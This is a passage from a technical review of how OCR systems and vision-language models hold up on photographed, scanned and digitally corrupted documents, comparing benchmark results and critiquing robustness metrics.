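The correlation between scores on clean pages and scores on real recaptures is 0.93, where 1 would put every system exactly on a straight line. A system that scores one point higher on clean pages tends to score about one point higher on real recaptures, so a clean test can separate strong systems from weak ones. It is much less useful for choosing among the ten systems with the best clean scores. Among those, the correlation is only 0.44, and scores on real recaptures range from 61.77 to 75.73.

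Effective robustness is a system's distance above or below the line:

effective robustness = real score − score that the line predicts

The line predicts 68.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 75.73, so its effective robustness is +7.1. TeleOCR's is −6.9 and Dolphin-v2's is −9.3. TeleOCR still beats most of the 58 systems on photographs, but it scores lower than the line predicts from its clean score.

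General VLMs average 2.3 points above the line, whole-page specialists 1.4 below and layout-first specialists 2.6 below. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general VLM, is 1.1 points below the line, and the specialist Logics-Parsing-v2 is 2.7 above. Because the slope is so close to one, these distances are mostly just the difference between a system's loss and the average loss. They would be more informative on a test where weak systems lost far more than strong ones.

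A large positive distance can also come from a low score on clean pages. Gemini-3.1-Pro has the largest distance, at +13.5, but if a formatting problem lowered its clean score, some of that apparent robustness isn't real. Gemini 3.6 Flash is a more convincing example of robustness because it did well on both versions.

### One collection under five conditions

Cui and colleagues built Real5-OmniDocBench from all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench v1.5. They captured each page under five conditions (scanned, warped, photographed from a screen, badly lit, and skewed), which made 6,775 images. They printed the paper versions on a 1,200-dot-per-inch office printer so that poor printing would not add to the damage. Real5 shows every page under all five conditions, whereas PureDocBench gives each page only one kind of real damage. Researchers can therefore use Real5 to compare skew with bad light on the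 same pages, as well as to compare each with the clean originals.

They tested 20 systems. The last column of this table is the scanned score minus the average of the other four.

| System | Kind | Scanned | Warped | Screen | Lighting | Skewed | Average drop from scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | Older pipeline | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Specialist VLM | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 | 20.7 |
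| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialist VLM | 92.11 | 85.97 | 82.54 | 89.61 | 77.47 | 8.2 |
| GLM-OCR | Specialist VLM | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 | 2.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Specialist VLM | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | General VLM | 84.43 | 76.26 | 76.75 | 80.88 | 75.00 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General VLM | 89.43 | 89.99 | 89.27 | 89.27 | 86.56 | 0.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | General VLM | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 | 0.3 |

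PP-StructureV3 and Gemini-3 Pro score less than five points apart on scans but more than 51 apart on skewed photographs. Gemini-3 Pro's score varies by only 0.67 points across conditions. PP-StructureV3's table score fell from 79.06 on scans to 25.27 on skewed photographs, and its text edit distance rose from 0.094 to 0.557.

The likely weak point is the step that finds blocks of text. Many layout-first systems mark each block with an upright rectangle, and on a tilted page a rectangle that covers one paragraph also includes parts of its neighbours. In *TeleOCR*, Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that flattening photographed pages with separate software substantially improved two-stage parsers. In that case the recogniser could often read the letters once the block was cropped properly.

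Successive versions of PaddleOCR-VL support the same conclusion. The original scored 77.47 on skewed pages, and version 1.5 scored 91.66. Version 1.5 outlines blocks with several points, which can follow a slanted or curved edge. Its training data also changed, so the new outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

Glare is part of the lighting condition, which has five set-ups: dim light, a shadow across part of the page, a colour cast, a flashlight that overexposes one area, and a transparent layer that bends the image. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored about 1.5 points lower under this condition than on scans, and GPT-5.2 about 3.6 points lower, while Gemini-3 Pro's score hardly changed. PP-StructureV3 lost 11.3 points and DeepSeek-OCR 2 lost 13.6. Cui and colleagues write that older pipelines often mistake reflections for the edges of blocks.

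Glare may lower scores more than these averages suggest, but the flashlight pictures have no separate scores. If they made up a fifth of the set and the other four set-ups did no harm, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's average loss of 1.5 points would mean a loss of about 7 points on pages with glare.

The paper also lacks the systems' scores on the original files, which are needed to calculate true losses. Recent papers give clean scores for many of the same systems, but on OmniDocBench v1.6, which adds harder pages and matches formulas differently. Subtracting across versions would therefore mix the effect of printing and photographing with differences in pages and scoring, which a matched design is meant to prevent. The scanned condition is the nearest baseline, although some of its pages are slanted, stapled or low in quality.

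### Highest score and smallest loss

Averaged over the five conditions, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a specialist with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 93.19, and the best general model, Gemini-3 Pro, scored 89.24. Cui and colleagues conclude from the average scores that compact specialists "consistently outperform much larger generalist models under physical stress". "Consistently" is too strong even for these averages, since eight of the 12 specialist VLMs scored below Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from early 2025.

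The conclusion changes if robustness means a small drop in score. From scans to the other four conditions, the six general VLMs dropped by 1.5 points on average and the 12 specialist VLMs by 6.7. PureDocBench also finds that general VLMs lose less. Much of the conflict therefore comes from comparing the highest score in one test with the smallest loss in the other. A specialist can lose more points and still score higher if its starting score is high enough, as PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 did against Gemini-3 Pro.

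For an office that has to read photographs, the score on photographs matters, not the drop from the clean score. General VLMs still lead PureDocBench by that measure, taking the first six places on its real images. The two benchmarks' results may differ partly because of which models were available. Real5's general models date mostly from 2025, while its winner came out in May 2026. PureDocBench includes general models from as late as August 2026.

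Specialisation is also mixed up with size, because most of the specialists in PureDocBench have 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Alibaba's general Qwen3.5 family, the loss on real images shrinks from 12.84 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 9.98 at 4 billion and 6.15 at 27 billion, and the two largest models do no better. The five general Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters lost 11.6 points on average, much closer to the whole-page specialists' 12.99. A good part of the general VLMs' advantage probably comes from their larger size.

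The clearest comparison is between a general model and a specialist of the same size. Tencent, Yu and colleagues' company, made the specialist WeVisDoc-4B by training Alibaba's general Qwen3-VL-4B further on documents. On PureDocBench, this raised the clean score from 72.04 to 79.59 and the real score from 59.61 to 69.14, so the gap between them shrank by about two points. The same training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's clean score by 12.7 points and its real score by 11.6, so the gap grew by about one point. At both sizes, the specialist read damaged pages far better than the general model it came from.

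That training covered much of what PureDocBench tests. Yu and colleagues generated pages from web code, then added paper, copier and camera effects as long as the text stayed readable. They removed material that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the training pages are still similar in kind to the test pages, so the gain might be smaller on other documents, such as typewritten archives.

### Why one parser scores 93 and 64

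PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has the best result on Real5, with 93.19 on scans and photographs, but a mediocre one on PureDocBench, with only 64.46 on sharp, clean pages. Image quality therefore cannot explain the difference. Baidu's PaddlePaddle team made both Real5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, so a home advantage is an obvious suspicion. Results from other companies help separate the possible causes.

| Captured images | Original pages | Who reports the score | PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 |
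|---|---|---|---|
| Real5, five conditions | OmniDocBench v1.5 | Baidu | 93.19 |
| Wild-OmniDocBench | OmniDocBench v1.5 | China Telecom | 87.36 |
| PureDocBench, real | Generated pages | Tencent | 61.63 |
| PureDocBench, real | Generated pages | PureDocBench's makers | 54.24 |

The bottom two rows use the same images, so the gap of 7.4 points must come from how each team ran the parser or scored its output. Yu and colleagues got 72.15 on the clean pages rather than 64.46. Their figure is more plausible because the previous version, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, scored 73.01 on the same pages, and an update that improved results elsewhere is unlikely to have lowered the score here by more than eight points. Reruns of other systems usually differ by less, but still by enough that a lead of one or two points in these tables means little. Cai and colleagues report 86.90 and 70.85 for their own TeleOCR on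 clean and real pages, against 87.16 and 69.08 in the original paper.

The top two rows start from the same pages but use different photographs. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 lost almost six points when the photographs came from someone other than Baidu, and its lead over MinerU2.5-Pro shrank from 4.2 points to 0.03. This is consistent with Baidu's model having a modest advantage on Baidu's photographs. But GLM-OCR, made by a different company, also scored about five points lower on Wild-OmniDocBench, so those photographs may be harder. Baidu's PP-StructureV3 finished second from last in Real5, which suggests the test wasn't built to favor everything the company makes. China Telecom also has an interest, since its TeleOCR leads the Wild-OmniDocBench table with 88.53.

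Changing the pages lowers the score most, by nearly 26 points between the second and third rows. One possible reason is that developers have tuned their parsers to OmniDocBench's kind of page, even if they never trained on the test itself. TeleOCR, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, MinerU2.5-Pro, GLM-OCR and Qianfan-OCR all score between 93.9 and 96.9 on OmniDocBench v1.6, but between 57 and 87 on PureDocBench's clean pages. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), which describes a 5-billion-parameter Tencent parser, reports a similar fall, from a record 96.96 on OmniDocBench v1.6 to 82.61 on PureDocBench's clean pages and 68.13 on the real ones.

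The generated pages may also be harder for all models. Gemini-3 Pro scored 92.91 on OmniDocBench v1.6, while its successor, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 70.04 on PureDocBench's clean pages. Developers have less reason to tune general models to one parsing test, so a drop this large suggests that much of the difference comes from the content or from how the reference answers are written.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's edit distance for text was 0.036 on Real5's scans and 0.263 on PureDocBench's clean pages in Tencent's run. Missing or misplaced blocks are a better explanation for the larger distance than misread characters, since the model is unlikely to have misread a quarter of the characters on sharp pages. Other parsers also omitted or misplaced blocks on clean pages. Logics-Parsing-v2, for example, left out one label and its 25% weight from a panel of company ratings while keeping the labels around it.

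Real5 is therefore good evidence that PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 can handle creases, tilt and poor light on the kinds of page it already reads well, but weak evidence about how it would do on a hospital's forms or a shipping firm's dashboards. An organisation could test the model on its own material by printing a few hundred of its digital documents and photographing them the way its customers do. It would already have the correct text to check the model's output against.

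### Photographs that nobody could read

The two test sets also treat illegible images differently. For Real5, Cui and colleagues ran several leading VLMs on every image and flagged the ones where all the models failed badly. People then checked the flagged images, and the team retook any with unreadable text until the result was good enough. Extreme blur and overexposure were among the reasons for a retake, so the test set probably leaves out the worst glare.

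Two people compared the versions of 492 suspect pages in PureDocBench at full resolution and found 83 real images, 5.6% of the total, whose text they could not reliably check. PureDocBench kept these images. Most were long pages squeezed into a single picture. The lost text included emergency contacts and a high-voltage warning.

In a trial with 51 of the systems, removing these images raised the average real score by 2.32 points, about a fifth of the average loss. All 1,475 clean pages stayed in, so the two sets no longer matched exactly. No system moved more than two places in the ranking.

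Neither approach can show which systems guess. Real5 removed most of the cases where guessing matters, and the score used for PureDocBench rewards guessing. Suppose a blurred line reads "Emergency contact: 555 0142", which has 27 characters. A system that makes out the shape of the line and writes "Emergency contact: 555 0199" needs two edits and scores 93%. A system that leaves the line out scores zero, and one that writes "unreadable" scores little more. The guess scores highest, although it is the only one of the three that would give someone the wrong telephone number.

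## Blur, noise and glare added by software

Printing and photographing pages is slow, and a single phone picture often combines blur, tilt and shadow. Software can instead add one fault to a clean image at a chosen strength. The original image and its correct answer don't change, so this is a matched design. But an artificial fault may not resemble a real one. On PureDocBench, systems lost more than three times as many points to physical recapture as to software damage.

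### From ImageNet-C to vision-language models

Most such tests follow the method that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) described in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for software that names the object in a picture, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. They applied each kind at five strengths, which made 75 damaged copies of every photograph. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked developers not to train on it, because they wanted to measure how well a system handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

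They compared each system with AlexNet, an early neural network, by dividing its error rates on damaged images by AlexNet's. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors. A second measure counts only the increase in errors caused by the damage:

relative corruption error = 100 × (damaged error − clean error) / (AlexNet's damaged error − AlexNet's clean error)

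ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, which means that damage reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. It was still more accurate than AlexNet on damaged images because its error rate on clean images was much lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had hardly improved.

Researchers have since adapted this method to VLMs. MLLM-IC (2025) covers 40 kinds of corruption and 34 abilities. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) applies similar corruptions to various existing tests. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests 11 open models with 49 distortions, using questions about many kinds of pictures.

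Saxena and colleagues found that the image damage most noticeable to people is often not the most harmful to a model. On one set of questions, strong darkening lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which jumbles nearby pixels as if seen through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of 42 distortions at full strength. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and from stretching parts of the image. They conclude that vision-language models tolerate changes in colour and brightness much better than changes in where details lie.

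### How OCR-Robust measures a loss

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applied the recipe to images of text. Its test, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions that require reading and then reasoning, such as working out a percentage increase from a chart. Of these, 482 concern documents, receipts, street scenes, handwriting and similar material, and 330 concern charts, geometry diagrams and tables. Each image has a clean version and 15 damaged ones, made with five corruptions at three strengths each.

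The test marks only the final answer, so a misread letter may not affect the score, but one wrong digit can lose all the marks for a question. Software first looks for an exact match, then GPT-4o judges answers that may differ only in wording. Human reviewers disagreed with three of the 367 GPT-4o judgements they checked.

Cheng and colleagues report three measures besides clean accuracy. Relative corruption retention (RCR) is the average share of clean accuracy that survives, with each share capped at 1:

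RCR = average of min(damaged accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

Worst-case retention (WCR) uses only the most harmful of the 15 conditions:

WCR = lowest damaged accuracy / clean accuracy

The corruption robustness index (CRI) combines both with clean accuracy:

CRI = ∛(clean accuracy / 100 × RCR × WCR)

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and scores 76%, 60% and 40% under three kinds of damage. It keeps 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50 of its clean accuracy, so its RCR is 0.73 and its WCR is 0.50. Its CRI is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 0.66. A second model with the same clean accuracy scores 60%, 60% and 56%, which gives it the same RCR but a WCR of 0.70 and a CRI of 0.74. The two models would be equally accurate for an office that received all three kinds of damage equally often, but the first would be much less accurate if most of the images had the third kind.

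CRI includes clean accuracy, so it doesn't measure robustness alone. If the first model scored 90% on clean images and kept the same shares of its accuracy on damaged ones, its CRI would rise from 0.66 to 0.69.

Chance also lowers both retention measures slightly. The cap on RCR discards any gain when a model happens to beat its clean score, and WCR uses the lowest of 15 results. Even a model unaffected by damage would probably score a little below 1 on both, so small differences between systems mean little.

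### How the choice of corruptions shapes the score

To choose the five corruptions, Cheng and colleagues tested 18 on six models, using 100 questions. They used four strengths and adjusted each corruption until the image differed from the original by a set amount on LPIPS, a software estimate of how different two pictures look. The table shows 13 of the 18 and gives the loss as a share of accuracy on clean images, so a model that got 60 questions right on clean images would get about 33 right with glass blur.

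| Corruption | Average loss (%) | Average gap in retention between two models (points) | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1 | 29.5 | No |
| Glass blur | 44.5 | 25.8 | Yes |
| Elastic distortion | 31.0 | 21.1 | Yes |
| Motion blur | 29.2 | 31.3 | Yes |
| Defocus blur | 26.9 | 20.7 | No |
| Colour shift | 23.0 | 11.2 | Yes |
| Snow | 21.7 | 21.1 | Yes |
| Slight rotation | 14.2 | 8.7 | No |
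| Gaussian noise | 11.9 | 20.5 | No |
| Glare | 11.6 | 16.5 | No |
| Darkening | 5.8 | 11.2 | No |
| Reduced contrast | 4.4 | 11.1 | No |
| Frost | 2.0 | 17.4 | No |

The most harmful corruptions move or mix the strokes of letters. Colour shift slides the red, green and blue layers apart by a few pixels, about the width of a stroke in ordinary scanned print, which leaves coloured copies beside each letter. Darkening and reduced contrast leave every stroke in place, which is probably why they have little effect. Real fading can do more harm because it can erase thin strokes.

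Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation because it made the text unrecognisable at moderate strength. They chose from the remaining corruptions those that greatly reduced accuracy, separated the models' scores, did steadily more harm as their strength increased, and differed from one another. This is a sensible way to build a test that ranks systems, but a poor way to predict accuracy in use. In the pilot, the five chosen corruptions reduced accuracy by 29.9% on average, compared with 18.2% for all 18. The selection also favours corruptions that separate the models' scores, so two systems may perform more similarly on an office's real images than on OCR-Robust. The final score gives snow the same weight as motion blur and gives low contrast no weight. JPEG compression was not among the 18 candidates.

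Some of the separation between models was probably chance. Frost reduced accuracy by only 2% on average, yet two models typically differed by 17 points in the share of clean-image accuracy they kept. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right on clean images, each answer that changes between right and wrong shifts that share by two points. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, they picked elastic distortion 98.4% of the time, colour shift 44.2% and glare 6.9%.

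The size of the loss also depended heavily on the set-up. In the main test, the 18 systems lost only about 6% of their accuracy on documents and 9% on charts under the same five corruptions, compared with about 30% in the pilot. The main test used different questions and fixed corruption settings that only approximated the strengths used in the pilot. A figure for how much accuracy a model loses to blur therefore means little without the strength of the blur and the type of question.

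### Why simulated glare may be too mild

Simulated glare caused an average loss of 11.6%, less than any kind of blur, but this may understate the harm from real reflections. The software imitates a reflection by laying a pale ellipse over the picture, with listed intensities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If it blends pixels with white in the usual way, an intensity of 0.8 raises black ink from 0 to 204 on a brightness scale that ends at 255, while white paper stays at 255. The letter is then faint but complete, and the pilot models coped well with low contrast. A real reflection can push both ink and paper to 255, erasing the letter.

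Cheng and colleagues wanted damage that left the questions answerable, so they would probably have had to exclude simulated glare, as they did pixelation, if it had been strong enough to erase text. Like PureDocBench, OCR-Robust would give a system no credit for reporting an erased total as unreadable.

Because glare affects only part of an image, the average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A loss of 11.6% could mean a slightly higher risk of error on every image, or complete failure on about one in nine of the questions that the model had answered correctly. The second case is easier for a user to fix, because tilting the page and retaking the photograph may be enough.

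### Charts and tables lost more than documents

Cheng and colleagues report an average WCR of 0.826 on documents and scene text and 0.676 on charts, geometry diagrams and tables, though the scores they list for individual systems average 0.828 and 0.685. Colour shift was one of the main causes of the gap. Under the strongest colour shift, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the second group.

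They suggest that charts and tables depend more on fine visual details. Context may also matter, because a reader can often guess a damaged word from the rest of the sentence, but the other bars in a chart seldom show how tall the blurred one is.

The table shows nine of the 18 systems. "Charts" includes diagrams and tables. The last column shows accuracy under the most harmful condition, calculated as clean accuracy multiplied by WCR.

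| System | Documents, clean (%) | Documents, WCR | Charts, clean (%) | Charts, RCR | Charts, WCR | Charts, lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 | 0.920 | 71.5 | 0.980 | 0.860 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 0.799 | 71.8 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 | 0.882 | 49.7 | 0.931 | 0.762 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 0.875 | 78.2 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 48.8 |
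| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 54.2 | 0.770 | 49.4 | 0.921 | 0.632 | 31.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 0.794 | 61.5 | 0.941 | 0.650 | 40.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8 | 0.838 | 55.5 | 0.912 | 0.738 | 40.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking | 65.2 | 0.796 | 48.8 | 0.910 | 0.665 | 32.4 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 0.753 | 26.4 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 21.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash was the most robust model overall. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons before answering, scored almost seven points higher than Gemini on clean charts but almost 13 points lower in the worst condition, so a buyer who tested only clean charts would have chosen the Qwen model.

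A system can also have high retention because it scored poorly on clean images. In the last two rows, the specialist parser PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 turns the image into text, and a language model answers from that text alone. With GPT-5.1 as the language model, this setup had the highest RCR of all 18 systems on charts, but it answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly on clean images. Plain text probably leaves out much of what a chart shows, such as the heights of unlabelled bars.

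Cheng and colleagues also point out that the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 kept a larger share of its accuracy than the 38-billion version. This is mostly because the larger model started with higher accuracy on clean images. The two models' lowest accuracies on charts are less than one point apart, and on documents the larger model is about three points ahead in the worst condition.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

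Cheng and colleagues' standard instruction was to give only the answer, but they also asked three open models to reason step by step first. On documents, step-by-step reasoning raised clean accuracy by 17 to 30 points and increased WCR for all three models. On charts, it raised clean accuracy by 5 to 27 points but had mixed effects on WCR, which fell from 0.632 to 0.594 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The paper concludes that reasoning improves accuracy but does not reliably prevent worst-case failures. Even for Qwen3-VL-8B on charts, though, the lowest accuracy rose from about 31% to 45% with reasoning, because accuracy on clean images was much higher to begin with. An office would be better off using reasoning if it could accept the extra time and cost. Reasoning can help a model catch a total that does not match its parts, but is less likely to help it recover a single number that has nothing to compare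 it with.

Real images often have several faults, so Cheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on pairs of corruptions. Pixelation with snow lowered its accuracy on documents from 61.6% to 49.0%, a drop almost twice the sum of the losses each caused alone. For most other pairs, the loss was closer to the sum or below it. On product photographs, two faults together did less damage than expected from their separate effects on the odds of a correct answer. These tests covered one model and medium-strength corruptions, which is too little evidence for a general rule about combined faults.

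### More fragile, or further to fall?

Gemini-3-Flash scored highest on clean images (66.7%) but lost the most under blur in the typography test in *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The 15 VLMs tested were shown short texts and asked four-option questions about the font, size, style and colour of the lettering. Most of these models can read such text easily, so the test measures how well they see its appearance.

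Zhou and colleagues then tested three of the models on images altered with noise, blur, compression and rotation. Gemini-3-Flash lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% throughout. The researchers call this a "capability-fragility trade-off" and suggest that the stronger model relies on fine details that blur destroys.

The weaker model had little room to fall, though. Colour questions make up a quarter of the test, and colour recognition stayed above 90% even with severe damage. A model that always recognises the colour and guesses everything else would score about 44%:

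25 + (75 × 0.25) = 43.75

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.1% on clean images, only about seven points above that floor, and fell about five points at worst. Gemini-3-Flash started 23 points above the floor and lost 17.3. Each model therefore lost roughly 70% to 75% of its margin above the floor. The figure for Qwen is very uncertain because its margin was so small, but the results do not show that the stronger model is more fragile. Even after blur, Gemini-3-Flash scored about the same as Qwen.

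Scores also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 scored 59.9% on clean images in Zhou and colleagues' main test but 53.5% in a second run. In the second run, its score rose to 61.8% with mild JPEG compression. Zhou and colleagues suggest that compression smooths out distracting noise, but much of the apparent benefit may come from the unusually low clean score.

Saxena and colleagues have a way to allow for this floor. They remove the image, record how many questions a model still answers correctly, and divide the loss from damage by what the image had added:

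relative corruption error = 100% × (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

This measure differs from the ImageNet-C measure of the same name. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on one of the test sets with clean images and 42.0% without images. The worst distortion lowered its score by 30.2 points, which is 63% of the benefit of seeing the images. The model still kept 67% of its clean accuracy, but that figure includes accuracy it would have had without the images. Retention on OCR-Robust probably looks too good for the same reason, because GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of its questions without any image. Some of those questions contained all the necessary numbers in their text.

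Across the wider evidence, stronger models do not appear to be generally more fragile. Clean accuracy and WCR correlate at 0.73 on documents across the 18 systems in OCR-Robust, so the more accurate systems tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy. On charts the correlation is close to zero. Urbanski and Peters likewise found that the best of their three models on clean exam pages, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also lost the least. Under their strongest blur, it answered about as many questions correctly as the two smaller models did on sharp pages. Errors rose most steeply near the highest levels of damage, so a test with only mild blur could have missed much of this difference.

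Some strong models really are fragile, however. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking started ahead of Gemini-3-Flash on charts and ended well behind, which its higher starting score cannot explain. GPT-5.2, by contrast, kept a smaller share of its accuracy than GPT-5.1 on both documents and charts but still scored higher in the worst condition.

### Right on average and right every time

The newest general VLMs in OCR-Robust's main results, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, are about a year old. Current models do better on ordinary images but still make occasional mistakes on simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI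 the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Much of this fall probably comes from the stricter rule alone. If errors occur at random, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. Likewise, if a model reads each number on a 20-number claim form with 99% accuracy, about 18% of forms will contain at least one error.

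Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models failed at least once, so the error rates are higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. The exam also does not compare clean and damaged versions of its pictures, so it shows that models make some errors without added damage, but not how many more blur would cause.

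A model with a better overall score can still be worse at a particular visual skill. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception, GPT-6 Astra did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models got the same 16% of the 2,876 questions wrong in all three runs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already measured consistency in 2019 with a second dataset, ImageNet-P, in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the picture's size changed at each step by an amount a person would hardly notice, the network ResNet-18 gave a different answer in 15.6% of steps.

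OCR-Robust does not report consistency of this kind, because even WCR is an average over hundreds of questions. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions correctly on clean images and 90 under each of five corruptions. Its RCR and WCR are both 0.90. If it gets the same ten questions wrong every time, it answers 90 correctly under all five corruptions, and staff can learn which kinds of image to check. If it gets a different ten wrong under each corruption, it answers only 50 correctly under all five, and staff have no small group of difficult images to set aside.

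## Models that replace what is written with what is likely

VLMs write fluent but wrong words largely because of their language prior. At each step, a VLM gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a token that fits the sentence needs less support from the image to be chosen.

### How expectation and image combine

A simplified formula describes the choice between two readings, A and B:

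odds of A over B = odds from the text alone × odds from the image alone

A VLM does not calculate the two parts separately, but the formula shows why a weak image matters. The odds in this table are invented. A smudge covers one character in the first two rows, while the print in the last row is clear.

| True text | Odds from the text alone | Odds from the image alone | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
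| "Return the signed form", *o* smudged | *form* over *farm*, 1,000 to 1 | *farm* over *form*, 2 to 1 | *form*, correct |
| Account number 4471 3209, 3 smudged | 3 and 8 equally likely | 8 over 3, 2 to 1 | 8, wrong |
| "Return the signed farm", clear | *form* over *farm*, 1,000 to 1 | *farm* over *form*, 200 to 1 | *form*, wrong |

The prior recovers the smudged word because only one reading makes sense, but it can't recover the account number, where any digit is possible. The 8 still looks as definite as the digits around it. In the last row, the prior overrides a clearly legible letter.

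In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sensible wording helped DeepSeek-OCR most when the model had the least visual detail. DeepSeek-OCR can compress a page into very few visual tokens. They tested it on 112 English pages at three token settings, then replaced key words with absurd ones of similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". The model's precision fell from 97.9% to 97.3% with the most visual tokens, and from 88.0% to 76.8% with the fewest.

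On pages of random letters, DeepSeek-OCR's precision at the lowest setting was only 19.8%, while PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, reached 89.5%. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from language rather than vision. That conclusion is too strong. Even at the highest setting, the model scored only 61.7% on random letters, although it read the absurd words almost perfectly, so it probably also has trouble writing out unfamiliar strings of letters that it can see.

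### Blurred labels that VLMs read better

Context is often useful on real blurred text. In *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026), volunteers filmed packaging, books and other household text while walking backwards for about eight seconds. The close-up at the start of each video supplied the correct text for the later frames. Half of all frames contained text less than 20 pixels tall.

Tang and Shin used F1 to score the words each system returned, ignoring word order. Across all the test frames, EasyOCR scored 0.296 and Tesseract 0.162, while Hawkeye, a 4-billion-parameter VLM they had trained on such videos, scored 0.728. Large general VLMs did about as well without that training. On a test set that also included photographs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.719 and the larger version of Hawkeye 0.730.

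Some of this advantage comes from better vision. On sharp, computer-generated eye charts, which offer little context, most of the VLMs read at least 90% of characters down to about 5 pixels tall. But context must help too. Tang and Shin note that "Nutrition Facts" is almost always followed by "Calories", so a model can infer that word from a faint trace. It cannot infer the number of calories this way.

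VLMs also added many words. Tang and Shin's starting model inserted 1.83 words for every word in the true text, and their training reduced this to 0.80. That is still about 60 extra words on a typical 77-word label, although repetition loops account for some of them. Tang and Shin acknowledge that the training may have rewarded some guessing, because the reference text for a blurred frame could include words no longer visible in it.

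### Altered words in clear print

Researchers at Amazon tested whether models also change text that is easy to see (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*). Their test, FaithC4, has 1,455 single pages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean). They altered about 5% of the characters on each page in up to three ways. In English, scrambling shuffled the inner letters of a word ("standard" became "sdanartd"), visual substitution used look-alike letters ("stsndord"), and random substitution left no trace of the original ("xkpmewqi"). They then rendered the pages sharply and treated the altered spelling as the correct answer.

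A model that returns "standard" for "sdanartd" has replaced visible letters with a likelier word. Unlike KIE-HVQA, a test that hides characters through blur and other damage, FaithC4 doesn't measure how models fill in missing characters.

The table shows results for ten of the 15 systems on the scrambled English pages. "Restored" means that the system wrote the original word instead of the scrambled one. The column for all scrambled words restored is the product of the two columns before it.

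| System | Scrambled words wrong (%) | Share of those errors that restored the original (%) | All scrambled words restored (%) | Words wrong on clean pages (%) | Untouched words wrong on scrambled pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| docTR | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 1.15 | 16.16 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
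| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.18 |
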